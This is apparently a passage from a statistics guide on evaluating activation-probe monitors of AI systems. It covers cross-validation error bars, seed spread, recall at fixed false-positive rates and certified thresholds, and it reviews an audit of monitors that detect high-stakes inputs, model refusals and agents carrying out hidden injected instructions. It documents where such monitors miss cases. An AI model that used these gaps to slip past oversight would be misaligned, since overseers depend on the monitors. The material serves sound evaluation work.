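The AUROC formulas given earlier estimate the test-sampling part of the spread. For an AUROC of 0.95 on 20 harmful and 200 harmless conversations, the standard error is about 0.023 with normally distributed scores and 0.034 by the Hanley–McNeil shortcut. Both are larger than the observed standard deviation of 0.016, but a standard deviation from five values is imprecise. If the true value were 0.023, the team would see 0.016 or less about a quarter of the time. The small folds can explain the whole spread, so the team has learned almost nothing about how much retraining changes the AUROC.

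Fold spread also depends on the number of folds. With ten folds, each would contain ten harmful conversations, and the part of the spread due to test sampling would grow from 0.023 to about 0.033. The error bar would be longer, even though the data would be the same and the average roughly as precise.

Cross-validation also never tests the probe that the team would deploy. Each fold's probe trains on 880 conversations, while the final probe would normally train on all 1,100, so the cross-validated score tends to slightly understate the final probe's performance. In one simulation with 200 examples, Bates and colleagues found an average cross-validated error of 26.7%, compared with a true error of 25.6% for models trained on all the data.

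### Why the folds are not independent

The usual way to get a confidence interval from the five AUROCs is to treat them as independent. The standard error of their mean is then 0.016/√5, or 0.007. With four degrees of freedom the t multiplier is 2.78, so the 95% interval is 0.95 ± 0.020.

The folds are not independent. Any two of the five probes share 660 of their 880 training conversations. Each test fold is also training data for the other four probes, so an unusual batch of conversations affects both the score on its own fold and the training of every other probe.

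Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out what this dependence does to the variance. Their analysis covers metrics that average one error per example, such as the error rate, where a wrong verdict counts as 1 and a correct one as 0. With n examples in folds of size m, the variance of the cross-validated average is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\sigma^2 + \frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma.$$

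Here σ² is the variance of a single example's error. The covariance between two errors in the same fold is ω, which arises because the same trained model made both predictions. The covariance between errors in different folds is γ, which arises because the models share training data and each example is used for both training and testing.

Even a tiny γ matters, because it applies to so many pairs. For the invented team, n is 1,100 and m is 220, so σ² has a weight of 0.0009 and γ a weight of 0.8. If γ were only a thousandth of σ², it would raise the variance by 88% and the standard error by 37%.

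The obvious remedy is to estimate all three quantities from the data, but Bengio and Grandvalet prove that no formula based on the errors from one cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of this variance for every data distribution. The core of the proof is short. The team can compute the average squared error, the average product of two errors in the same fold, and the average product of two errors in different folds. If μ is the expected error, these averages have expected values of

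$$\sigma^2+\mu^2, \qquad \omega+\mu^2, \qquad \gamma+\mu^2.$$

To reproduce the variance formula, the estimator must weight its three terms by 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n. The weights must also add up to zero to cancel the unknown μ², but these add up to one. Subtracting the square of the observed average doesn't help, because on average that square exceeds μ² by exactly the variance being estimated.

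The team wants to know how much an average varies but has observed it only once. Repeating the cross-validation with new random folds doesn't solve this, because the new average comes from the same conversations. The theorem doesn't rule out estimators that are good under extra assumptions or that require more than an ordinary cross-validation.

The dependence matters more in some cases than in others. Bengio and Grandvalet simulated ten-fold cross-validation of a linear regression with 30 features. On clean data, γ contributed a large part of the variance in small samples but little in large ones, where all the training sets produced nearly the same model. When they added outliers, γ contributed about as much as σ² even with 20 examples per fitted weight.

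### The Nadeau–Bengio correction

A common adjustment comes from Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. They studied repeated random splits, in which a researcher divides the data at random into a training part and a test part, J times over, so the test parts can overlap. If s is the standard deviation of the J scores, the corrected standard error is

$$\text{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{1}{J}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}.$$

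With five folds, the square root is √(1/5 + 1/4) = 0.67 instead of the naive √(1/5) = 0.45. This raises the invented team's standard error to 0.0106 and widens its interval from ±0.020 to ±0.029.

The correction assumes that the correlation ρ between any two scores equals the test part's share of the data, here one fifth. The correct term to add is then ρ/(1 − ρ), which gives 1/4. This value of ρ is a reasonable guess for random splits, because even if every split produced the same classifier, the examples shared between two test parts would alone produce a correlation of one fifth.

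The test folds in K-fold cross-validation never overlap, so if every fold produced the same classifier, the correlation would be zero and the naive standard error would be right. Any correlation has to come from the training data, and there is no reason why it should be exactly one fifth, so the correction is a heuristic for K-fold results. It widens every five-fold interval by a factor of 1.5 and every ten-fold interval by 1.45, whatever the data and the classifier. Bates and colleagues similarly criticize Nadeau and Bengio's estimates for not addressing the covariance that causes the problem.

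The correction still seems better than nothing, and an author who uses it should name it. Good evidence supports it for random splits. In experiments described below, uncorrected intervals from repeated splits contained the true value much too rarely, while corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

### The average model or the fitted one

A team that cross-validates and then trains a final probe wants to know that probe's error. Cross-validation mostly estimates the average error of probes trained on datasets like the team's, so even an interval with the correct width mostly describes that average.

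Bates and colleagues prove this for ordinary least squares, which fits a linear model by minimising squared errors. They show that the cross-validated error depends on the data only through the residuals, the differences between the observed outcomes and the fitted values. The true error of the fitted model depends only on its weights. When the noise is normal, the weights and the residuals are independent given the features, which is a classical result. The cross-validated error therefore gives no information about whether the noise has led to bad weights. Cross-validation on a second dataset, with the same features and fresh noise, would predict the first model's error equally well.

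They also show that when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, the correlation between the cross-validated error and the fitted model's error falls to zero. The cross-validated error is then a more precise estimate of the average error than of the fitted model's error. If the number of features stays fixed while the data grow, the two errors become too close for the distinction to matter. The same results hold for a single train–test split followed by retraining on all the data, and for bootstrap methods that retrain.

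Most probes are not least-squares models, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. In simulations with logistic regression, the correlation was larger than for least squares but still small. With ridge regression, which penalises large weights, it reached about 15%. A cross-validated AUROC of 0.95 is probably good evidence about the team's training method but weak evidence about whether this training set produced an unusually good or bad probe.

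### Coverage of the naive interval and nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues also tested how often intervals from cross-validation contain the true error. Their naive interval treats all n held-out errors as independent, much like a Wilson interval computed from the combined confusion matrix of all folds.

Their main example has 90 data points with 1,000 features, only four of which matter, and uses a logistic regression that sets most weights to zero. Naive intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. With 100 data points and 20 features, the naive intervals did better but still missed the fitted model's error in 14% to 18% of cases. Training a probe often resembles the 1,000-feature example. The one-layer activations that McKenzie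 and colleagues take from Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 dimensions, and a team may have only a hundred positive examples.

Their alternative, nested cross-validation, measures how wrong a cross-validation is by checking it against data it has not used:

1. Divide the data into K folds and set one aside.
2. Run a cross-validation on the remaining K − 1 folds to get an estimated error.
3. Train a model on all of those K − 1 folds and measure its error on the fold set aside.
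4. Square the difference between the two errors, and separately estimate the sampling variance of the error on the fold set aside.
5. Repeat for every fold and for many random divisions, and average.

The squared difference in step 4 is too large, because the error on the fold set aside is itself noisy. Subtracting the sampling variance corrects for this:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\widehat{\text{Err}}-\text{Err}_{XY})^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\widehat{\text{Err}}-\bar e_{\text{out}})^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar e_{\text{out}}-\text{Err}_{XY})^2\big].$$

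In this formula, Êrr is the cross-validated error from step 2, ē_out is the error on the fold set aside, and Err_XY is the true error of the model from step 3. After a small adjustment for sample size, the square root of the result replaces the naive standard error.

The interval is for the fitted model's error, although the proof shows that cross-validation estimates the average error more precisely. Bates and colleagues explain that they can estimate the estimate's squared deviation from the fitted model's error, but don't know how to do so for the average error. An interval around a poor estimate can still be valid if it is wide enough.

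With 90 examples and 1,000 features, the nested intervals missed the fitted model's error about 13% of the time. With 20 features, they missed it 5% to 8% of the time, so they were somewhat wider than necessary. When the task was to predict crime rates from 50 communities, they missed it 14% of the time, even though they were 2.8 times as wide as the naive intervals.

The method needs about 1,000 times as many model fits as ordinary cross-validation, because a stable result takes around 200 random divisions. A small logistic regression took about ten seconds, but McKenzie and colleagues report up to two hours for training larger probes on one GPU. At two hours each, 10,000 fits would take more than two years.

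### Intervals for large samples and for one split

*Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Bayle, Janson and colleagues, 2020) reaches a much more favourable conclusion about almost the same naive interval. It proves that the coverage of its interval converges to the stated level as the dataset grows. When each prediction is scored as right or wrong, this interval is the Wald interval computed from all n held-out predictions.

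Part of the explanation is that this interval has a different target, the average true error of the K models that the cross-validation trained. Those models stay fixed, so the interval doesn't have to account for the variation that other training sets would introduce. For the invented team, the target would be the average true error of five particular probes, none of which it plans to deploy.

The proof also assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that the training algorithm is stable. Stability means roughly that replacing one training example barely changes the model's losses on new examples, and this change must shrink fast enough as the dataset grows. Bayle and colleagues tested the intervals on particle-physics and flight-delay data, with ten folds and 700 to 11,000 examples. They chose stable settings, such as strong regularisation (a penalty on large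 weights) and shallow decision trees. Coverage was near 95% even with 700 examples.

With weaker regularisation of a neural network and deeper trees, tests for a difference between two algorithms gave false positives more often than the intended 5%. The intervals for a single algorithm remained reliable because the ordinary noise in the errors was large compared with the effect of instability.

The two sets of results are compatible. Bates and colleagues found the worst coverage with 50 to 200 examples and many features, and they expect the naive interval to work better with more examples per feature and more regularisation. The remaining disagreement is mainly over what a user wants to know. A probe trained on thousands of examples with strong regularisation is probably close to the case where the naive interval works well, but one trained on a hundred positives may not be.

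Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, choose another target, the model trained on one designated part of the data, which the team could actually deploy. The rest of the data gives a direct but noisy estimate of its performance. Pan and colleagues improve on this estimate by making about 40 further random splits and training a model on each. They assume that the true performances of all these models follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. In the simpler version of their method, the estimate for the designated model is a weighted average,

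$$\frac{\hat\theta_0/\text{SE}_0^2+\hat\mu/\hat\tau^2}{1/\text{SE}_0^2+1/\hat\tau^2},$$

where θ̂₀ is its own test result, SE₀ is that result's standard error and μ̂ is the average over all splits.

Suppose the designated probe scored 0.97 with a standard error of 0.023, the average over all splits was 0.95, and the true AUROCs varied with a standard deviation of 0.01. The estimate of the probe's true AUROC would then be 0.953, with 16% of the weight on its own score and 84% on the average. The high score was probably luck, because the test noise is much larger than the variation in true AUROCs.

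This is compatible with the proof that cross-validation hardly tracks the fitted model's error. The weighted average relies only on the fact that a probe from a consistent training method is likely to be close to the average, so cross-validation doesn't have to detect what is special about the designated probe.

In simulations with 150 examples, the combined estimate was about as accurate as the better of its two components, or more so. Pan and colleagues found that the nominal 95% intervals for AUROC had coverage of only 85% to 93%, depending on the size of the test part, so they tend to be a little too narrow.

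| Interval | What it is about | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, from all held-out errors | Average true error of the K models trained in the cross-validation | Many independent examples and a stable training algorithm |
| Nested cross-validation | True error of the model fitted to all the data | Independent examples and a model that is cheap to train |
| Random-effects estimate from many splits | True performance of the model trained on one designated part | Performances roughly normal across splits; coverage for AUROC somewhat low |

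If the team already has the separate test of 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations, it doesn't need these methods to describe its frozen probe. They are for teams that can't spare the data for such a test, or that want to evaluate the training method.

### Grouped folds

All of these intervals assume independent examples. If the 100 harmful training conversations are 20 scenarios in five paraphrases each, a random division into folds makes the interval too narrow and, worse, the score too high. All five paraphrases of a given scenario land in the same fold only about once in a thousand divisions, so almost every harmful test conversation has a paraphrase in the training data, and the probe can do well by recognising the scenario.

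The solution is to keep each scenario and any harmless variants of it in the same fold. Each fold then contains only four harmful scenarios, so the spread across folds will probably increase. The average will usually fall, but it will describe performance on new scenarios.

Synthetic training data often have this structure. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o invent situations and then write several prompts for each one, with different tones, lengths and languages. Cross-validation on such data needs grouped folds, with all prompts for a situation in the same fold, if the claim is about new situations. If the claim is about unfamiliar datasets, each fold should be a whole dataset, and the small number of datasets then limits how precise the estimate can be.

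### Pooled and fold-averaged AUROC

The average of 0.95 came from computing an AUROC within each fold. One could instead pool the held-out scores of all 1,100 conversations and compute a single AUROC. When the folds are equal in size and class mix, both methods give the same accuracy and recall, but their AUROCs can differ greatly.

A pooled AUROC compares scores from different probes. Of the 100,000 pairs of harmful and harmless conversations, only 20,000 have both conversations from the same fold. In the other 80,000, different probes scored the two conversations, and their scores may not be on the same scale.

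In a cross-validation with two equal folds, each probe might rank its own fold perfectly. If the second probe's scores are all higher than the first's, every harmless conversation in the second fold scores above every harmful one in the first. A quarter of all harmful-harmless pairs are then in the wrong order, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75, while the average of the two folds' AUROCs is 1.

Leave-one-out cross-validation makes every example its own fold. A single conversation has no AUROC, so scores must be pooled across folds, which can give badly misleading results. For example, a classifier could ignore each conversation's content and output the share of harmful examples in its training data. With 100 harmful conversations out of 1,100, it would score each harmful conversation at 99/1,099 and each harmless one at 100/1,099. Its pooled AUROC would be 0, rather than the 0.5 expected from an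 uninformative classifier.

A deployed monitor uses one probe, so the fold average is usually closer to what the team wants to know. The pooled value helps show whether scores from separately trained probes are comparable enough to keep the same threshold after retraining.

The theory above doesn't automatically apply to either version, because AUROC is an average over pairs of examples rather than single examples. Bayle and colleagues cite work by LeDell and others that gives a valid large-sample standard error for cross-validated AUROC. This result requires a limited number of folds and a training method that converges to a fixed classifier as the data grow.

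### Seed spread

Suppose three training runs that differ only in their seed give AUROCs of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 on the same test conversations. The mean is 0.96, the standard deviation is 0.01 and the standard error is 0.0058.

Three runs give only two degrees of freedom, so the t multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 and the interval is 0.96 ± 0.025. Using the normal multiplier, 1.96, would give ±0.011, but intervals calculated that way contain the true mean only about 81% of the time. Intervals that extend one standard error to each side contain it about 58% of the time.

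A few more runs narrow the 95% interval a lot. The table gives its half-width as a multiple of the standard deviation between runs.

| Runs | t multiplier | Half-width in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 2.05 | 0.37 |

The standard deviation is also very uncertain with three runs. If the results are normally distributed, an observed standard deviation of 0.01 is compatible with a true value from 0.005 to 0.063. Three runs are therefore too few to show that training is stable, although they can reveal severe instability.

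Seed spread can also be exactly zero. A linear probe trained by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a convex loss with a single lowest point. If the optimiser reaches that point, every seed produces the same weights and therefore the same AUROC. The spread is then zero whether the test set has 30 conversations or 30,000. This correctly measures the effect of the seed, but showing it as an error bar makes a result from 30 conversations look exact.

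Seeds can still matter for a linear probe if training stops early or if the seed also determines which examples go into the training set. They can matter more for designs such as the attention probe, which learns one set of weights for how much each token counts and another for what each token contributes. The attention probe's loss is not convex, so training from different starting points can produce different probes.

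The spread across random seeds doesn't include variation from the choice of training data, so even a large spread can understate how much a probe retrained on new data would differ.

### Error bars from three runs

McKenzie and colleagues draw error bars from three training runs for both their probes and fine-tuned language models, which usefully shows how much the results vary from run to run. The paper reports substantial variation between seeds for the fine-tuned models, especially in how two of them generalised to unfamiliar data. A reader who saw only one run of each could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

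These bars leave out test-sampling error, which differs greatly between the six test sets. The sets range from 86 to 2,984 conversations. At an AUROC of 0.91, close to the paper's reported average for its probes, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.033 for the smallest test set and 0.006 for the largest. A bar from three seeds would not reflect this difference, because every run is tested on the same conversations.

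The average over the six datasets also has test-sampling error. If the AUROC were 0.91 on each and all six counted equally, the 95% interval for the average on these kinds of data would be about ±0.013. Two thirds of the variance would come from the set of 86 conversations. A deterministic prompted model with a similar AUROC would have about the same uncertainty, although the chart gives it no bar. (These widths are for each score separately. The difference between two monitors tested on the same conversations can be more precise.)

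It would have been easy to add test-sampling intervals to the chart, because they need only the stored scores and no further training.

### Seeds and test examples together

A crossed bootstrap includes both seed variation and test-sampling variation in one interval. "Crossed" means that every trained probe scores every test conversation.

1. Train R probes that differ only in their seed, and store the score that each gives to each test conversation.
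2. Draw R probes at random, with replacement.
3. Draw 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations with replacement. If the conversations are related, draw whole clusters.
4. Compute the AUROC of each drawn probe on these conversations, and average the results.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

All the probes in a resample must face the same conversations. Suppose the three runs above have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the test-sampling standard error is 0.015. The standard error of the average AUROC is then approximately

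$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01^2}{3}+0.015^2} = 0.016.$$

If the program drew a separate set of conversations for each probe, it would treat the test as three independent tests, so the test-sampling part would shrink to 0.015/√3 and the total would be 0.010. More seeds cannot remove the test-sampling error, because a conversation that is hard for one probe is usually hard for the others.

This interval applies to the average probe over all seeds. A team that plans to train once more and deploy the result should draw a single probe in step 2. The standard error is then √(0.01² + 0.015²), or 0.018. For a probe already trained and frozen, only the test-sampling part of the error applies.

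The crossed bootstrap works poorly with three seeds. All three draws are the same probe in one resample out of nine, and the bootstrap underestimates the seed part of the standard error by about 18%. Adding the variances by hand, as in the formula above, is simpler. In this example the seeds contribute only 13% of the total variance, so a multiplier close to 1.96 is adequate and the interval is about 0.96 ± 0.03. The 13% is a guess, because three runs are too few to rule out a much larger seed spread. Either method would be more reliable with ten or more seeds.

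To also include the choice of training data, the team would have to replace the R seeds with R training sets, ideally collected separately, and again test every probe on the same conversations. Ordinary cross-validation can't provide these scores, because all but one of its probes trained on any given conversation, and only the remaining probe can score it fairly.

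## Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

AUROC is computed without a threshold, but an alarm needs one, so papers on monitors often report "recall at 1% FPR", the share of harmful conversations that a probe catches when it flags 1% of the harmless ones. Researchers usually set the threshold so that 1% of the harmless test conversations score above it, then count the harmful conversations above the same threshold. With 1,000 harmless conversations, the threshold is the eleventh-highest harmless score, which leaves ten above it. If 90 of 100 harmful conversations also score above it, the reported recall is 0.90.

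The Wilson interval for a recall of 90 out of 100 treats the threshold as fixed, but a different sample of 1,000 harmless conversations would have given a different threshold.

### How much the threshold adds

The same problem arises with medical tests, where researchers set a cutoff from the results of healthy patients. Zhou and Qin (2003), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity at a Fixed Level of Specificity*, give a large-sample variance for the resulting recall. If R is the recall at an intended FPR of α, it is

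$$\text{Var}(\hat R) \approx \frac{R(1-R)}{n_+} + \left(\frac{f_+(c)}{f_-(c)}\right)^2\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n_-}.$$

The first term is the ordinary binomial variance from n₊ harmful conversations. In the second term, α(1 − α)/n₋ is the variance of the true FPR at a threshold set using n₋ harmless conversations. The densities f₊ and f₋ measure how common scores near the threshold c are in each class. Their ratio, f₊/f₋, is the slope of the ROC curve at c, which is how much recall the probe gains per unit of FPR.

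That slope can be steep at low FPRs. A second invented probe also has an AUROC of 0.95, and its scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes. Its recall at 1% FPR is 0.50, and the slope there is 15, so an error of 0.3 percentage points in the FPR changes recall by almost five points. The table shows the standard errors with 100 harmful conversations.

| Harmless conversations | From the threshold | From the harmful sample | Total |
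|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.149 | 0.050 | 0.157 |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.069 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.050 | 0.052 |

The first row is only a rough guide, because the normal approximation is poor when one or two scores determine the threshold. With 1,000 harmless conversations, a 95% interval that ignores sampling error in the threshold would contain the true recall only about 85% of the time. Increasing the number of harmless conversations from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts the total standard error of recall by a quarter, although it barely reduced the standard error of AUROC. At 5% FPR, the slope is about 3, and the threshold contributes less than half as much as the harmful sample does.

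### A frozen threshold with two Wilson intervals

The simplest solution is to stop reporting recall at exactly 1% FPR. Instead, the team sets the threshold on separate data, measures recall and FPR on the test set, and reports each with its own Wilson interval. For the first invented probe, recall is 0.90 (0.826 to 0.945) and FPR is 1.0% (0.54% to 1.83%). Both intervals describe the probe at the threshold the operator would use.

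Reporting the first interval alone as "recall at 1% FPR" would be a mistake, because the threshold's true FPR could be almost twice that. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) warn in *pROC*, the paper describing their ROC analysis software, that intervals at a fixed threshold and at a fixed error rate "answer different questions". They use a neurological grade to predict which of 141 patients will recover poorly from a brain haemorrhage. At one fixed threshold, the 95% interval is 26% to 54% for recall and 1% to 11% for FPR. At an FPR of exactly 10%, the interval for recall is 33% to 69%.

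The two Wilson intervals come from separate conversations, so both contain their true values in about 90% (0.95²) of tests. A team whose claim depends on both can use 97.5% intervals instead. For the invented probe, these intervals run from 0.81 to 0.95 for recall and from 0.5% to 2.0% for FPR.

### Choosing the threshold again in every resample

A researcher who wants to compare probe designs at a common FPR can't avoid the harder question. The bootstrap can answer it if it repeats the choice of threshold:

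1. Draw 1,000 harmless conversations with replacement and place a new threshold so that 1% of them score above it.
2. Draw 100 harmful conversations with replacement and compute the share above the new threshold.
3. Repeat thousands of times and take percentiles of the recalls.

This lets both test samples vary, and the threshold varies with the harmless sample. The interval is for recall at the unknown threshold whose true FPR is 1%. Computing the threshold once and resampling only the harmful conversations leaves out the second variance term. The same mistake is possible with any quantity estimated from the data. *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis in the Presence of an Imperfect Reference* (2026) re-estimates a parameter of its ROC model in every resample and reports that keeping this parameter fixed can lead to substantial undercoverage.

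Even with a new threshold in every resample, the bootstrap can fail badly on small samples. Platt, Hanley and Yang (2000) proposed a BCa interval for this problem in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity of a Quantitative Diagnostic Test*, and Zhou and Qin tested it. With 20 positives, 20 negatives, an FPR of 20% and a true recall of 0.93, the 95% BCa interval contained the true recall only 71% of the time. In a real dataset of 21 melanomas and 51 benign skin lesions, recall at 10% FPR was 0.71, but the BCa interval was [1.00, 1.00], which doesn't contain the estimate.

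To correct this, Zhou and Qin add the extra successes and failures from the Agresti–Coull method to the recall count in every resample. Their interval is the mean of the resampled recalls plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of those recalls. This raised coverage from 71% to 93% in the simulation and gave an interval of 0.29 to 0.93 for the melanoma data. They still consider it unsatisfactory for small samples when the true recall is 0.95 or higher. *A smooth ROC curve estimator based on log-concave density estimates* (2011) reports better coverage in one such case from smoothing the score distributions first, but this requires an assumption about their shape.

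At very low FPRs, the bootstrap can also miss threshold errors in one direction, and no adjustment to the recall count can fix this. Suppose the team has only 100 harmless conversations and sets the threshold at the highest of their scores. About 63% of resamples contain the top-scoring conversation and give the same threshold, and the rest give a lower one. No resample can give a higher threshold, although the threshold with a true FPR of 1% lies above all 100 scores in 37% of samples.

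### A certified threshold

An operator may care more about a guarantee that the FPR is at most 1% than about recall at exactly 1% FPR. Order statistics, the scores sorted from highest to lowest, can provide this guarantee without assuming a shape for the score distribution.

The team collects m new harmless conversations for calibration, which means setting the threshold, and puts the threshold at the highest score among them. Now consider the score that a share α of all harmless conversations exceed. The threshold's true FPR is above α only if all m calibration scores fall below that score. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so for independent conversations the probability of a bad threshold is (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this probability at or below δ, the team needs

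$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the minimum numbers are:

| Highest acceptable FPR | Harmless calibration conversations |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the threshold is set at the highest score among 100 harmless conversations, the true FPR exceeds α with probability (1 − α)¹⁰⁰. This probability is 5% at α = 2.95%, so the true FPR can still be near 3%. The true FPR is above 1% in 37% of such calibrations.

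A threshold at the very top of the harmless scores usually sacrifices recall. With more data the team can go down to the r-th highest score. The true FPR then exceeds α if fewer than r calibration scores lie above the critical score, which has probability

$$\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{m}{k}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{m-k}.$$

The team picks the largest r that keeps this sum at or below δ. For 1,000 conversations and a 1% limit, r is 5, so only four calibration conversations may score above the threshold. The obvious choice, a threshold with ten conversations above it, would have a true FPR over 1% in 58% of calibrations. The certified threshold has a true FPR of about 0.5% on average, so the team uses only about half of the permitted false alarms and loses whatever recall the rest would have added.

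This method comes from Neyman–Pearson classification, which minimises one type of error while keeping the other below a limit. *Neyman-Pearson classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2018) presents a general algorithm for it, with disease diagnosis and spam detection as typical uses. At 95% confidence, one team in twenty could still choose a threshold whose true error rate is above the limit, and the rate would stay above it for as long as the team used that threshold.

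The guarantee requires that the calibration examples be independent and come from the population the monitor will face, and that the probe be frozen before calibration. If the limit applies to tasks, m is the number of tasks, however many conversations each contains. When many scores are tied, as can happen with whole-number ratings, the alarm should go off only for scores strictly above the threshold, so that ties can only lower the FPR.

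Recall needs its own interval, computed from the harmful examples, because certification does not measure it. *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* splits its data this way, using held-out negatives only to set the threshold and held-out positives only to evaluate the classifier.

| Procedure | What varies | What stays fixed | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
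| Frozen threshold, two Wilson intervals | Harmful and harmless test examples | Probe and threshold | Recall and FPR of this alarm |
| Bootstrap with a new threshold each time | Harmful and harmless test examples, and the threshold | Probe | Recall where the true FPR is 1% |
| Certified threshold | Harmless calibration examples, and the threshold | Probe | FPR of at most 1%, with 95% confidence |

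### Test sets too small for the stated rate

The 86-conversation MTS Dialog test set of McKenzie and colleagues contains 43 low-stakes conversations. One false positive among these gives an FPR of 2.3%, so no threshold can give an observed FPR between 0% and 2.3%. Even a threshold at the highest of the 43 scores could have a true FPR of 6.7%. Software that interpolates between points on the ROC curve will still return a recall at 1% FPR, but 43 conversations contain almost no information about it.

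McKenzie and colleagues report that their best probe detects 43% of high-stakes cases at 1% FPR, compared with 55% for the best language-model baseline. The error bars reflect only variation between training runs, so they leave out the uncertainty in the threshold. McKenzie and colleagues also suggest using a probe as a first filter with an FPR of 20% to 40%, with a second monitor checking whatever it flags. Even the smallest test set can be useful for evaluating a probe in that range, because about 9 to 17 of its 43 low-stakes conversations would score above the threshold.

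*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports recall at 10% FPR in its appendices, a more realistic choice for small test sets. Its two safety datasets have 200 test prompts each. If half of the resulting conversations were safe, ten safe conversations would lie above the threshold. In 95% of repeated tests, a threshold chosen this way would have a true FPR between about 6% and 18%. That range is still wide, but the threshold no longer depends on a single conversation.

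When a study has very few negatives, it should describe its sample and claim no more. *An Exploratory Pilot Analysis of Paired PD-L1 and Siglec-15 SPR Sensorgrams* (2026), a small study of cancer markers, sets its cutoffs to allow zero, one or two false positives among ten healthy patients and calls the results "explicitly descriptive". This label is appropriate because a cutoff at the highest of ten healthy scores could have a true FPR of 26%.

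### Certified thresholds in Gao's audit

Gao used certified thresholds to test whether monitors with a high AUROC also work as alarms in four settings. In the first, a probe detects high-stakes inputs in data from McKenzie and colleagues. In LASR, it predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request. In AgentDojo, it predicts whether an agent will carry out a hidden instruction, and in ST-WebAgentBench, whether a browser agent will fail its task. Gao set each threshold on separate calibration data, for FPR limits of 5% and 10% with 95% confidence, then applied it unchanged to the test data.

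The table shows the monitors that use only activations. "Negatives" are the independent calibration units, such as requests or whole security cases.

| Setting | Negatives | AUROC | Recall, 5% limit | Recall, 10% limit | Realised FPR, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 0.945 | 50% | 65% | 2.0% |
| LASR | 372 | 0.934 | 72% | 78% | 8.7% |
| AgentDojo, last token | 100 | 0.803 | 5% | 53% | 18.7% |
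| AgentDojo, mean activation | 100 | 0.922 | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

Gao had set 80% recall at both limits as the minimum for a useful alarm, and none of these monitors reached it. Adding text-based features raised the AUROC on high-stakes inputs to 0.957, but recall at the two limits was still only 64% and 74%.

The shortfall is partly due to the small number of calibration examples. With 69 negatives and a 5% limit, only the highest score qualifies as a threshold, and the high-stakes monitor's realised FPR was 1%. In LASR, the certified threshold caught 78% of refusals. An uncertified threshold set to a 10% FPR on the calibration data would have caught 81%, but with a realised FPR of 11.4%. At the 5% limit, even the uncertified threshold caught only 75%, so more calibration data alone would probably not have been enough.

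ST-WebAgentBench has too few negatives to certify any threshold at a 10% false-positive rate (FPR). That limit requires at least 29 calibration units. The benchmark has 23, and the lowest FPR that number can certify is 12.2%. The monitor therefore never raises an alarm. Gao sensibly reports this as an abstention, since reporting a realised FPR of 0% would make it look like a success.

An exploratory experiment on LASR shows that the monitor with the higher AUROC can be the worse alarm at a fixed FPR limit. Gao trained a monitor to rank well at FPRs below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the certified 10% limit rose from 78% to 81% and the realised FPR fell. One example is enough to show that this can happen, but it is weak evidence for the training method, because Gao had already seen the test results and a version for the 5% limit did much worse.

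### What 0 out of 38 can show

The mean-activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but missed all 38 positive cases at the 5% limit. The Wilson interval given earlier, 0% to 9.2%, is for recall at the locked threshold, which may differ from recall at a 5% FPR. The monitor also raised no false alarms in 75 negative cases (Wilson interval 0% to 4.9%), so the threshold may have been stricter than necessary.

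The 10% limit gives a partial check on whether the threshold was too strict. At that limit the threshold was lower, and the monitor caught 4 of the 38 cases (Wilson interval 4% to 24%), still with no false alarms. An overly strict threshold therefore explains some of the misses, but recall was poor even at the lower threshold.

The AUROC of 0.92 and the recall aren't quite comparable, because the AUROC comes from ranking individual attempts, while recall counts cases with up to ten attempts each. Gao also labels the result as having insufficient support, because it rests on 38 positive cases and Gao had set a minimum of 40 in advance. Two more positive cases would still have left recall at the 5% limit at no more than 2 out of 40.

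### Sampling error or a shift in the data

The AgentDojo monitor that reads the last token had the opposite problem. At the 10% limit, it raised false alarms in 14 of 75 negative cases, or 18.7%. The Wilson interval is 11.5% to 28.9%, so if the threshold's true FPR were 10% or less, test-sampling error alone would not easily explain this result.

But the threshold was also an estimate, and unlucky calibration cases could have put it too low. Gao's check accounts for both sources of error. The threshold was the fifth-highest score among 100 calibration negatives. If calibration and test cases come from the same population, the number of test negatives above the threshold follows a beta-binomial distribution. This is a binomial distribution whose probability, here the threshold's unknown FPR, itself follows a Beta distribution with parameters 5 and 96. The expected number of false alarms among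 75 test cases is 3.7, and the probability of 14 or more is 0.0017.

Ignoring the threshold's uncertainty would have made the evidence look much stronger. If the threshold's true FPR were exactly the expected 5%, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would be about 0.00002, roughly a hundred times smaller than the probability that accounts for this uncertainty.

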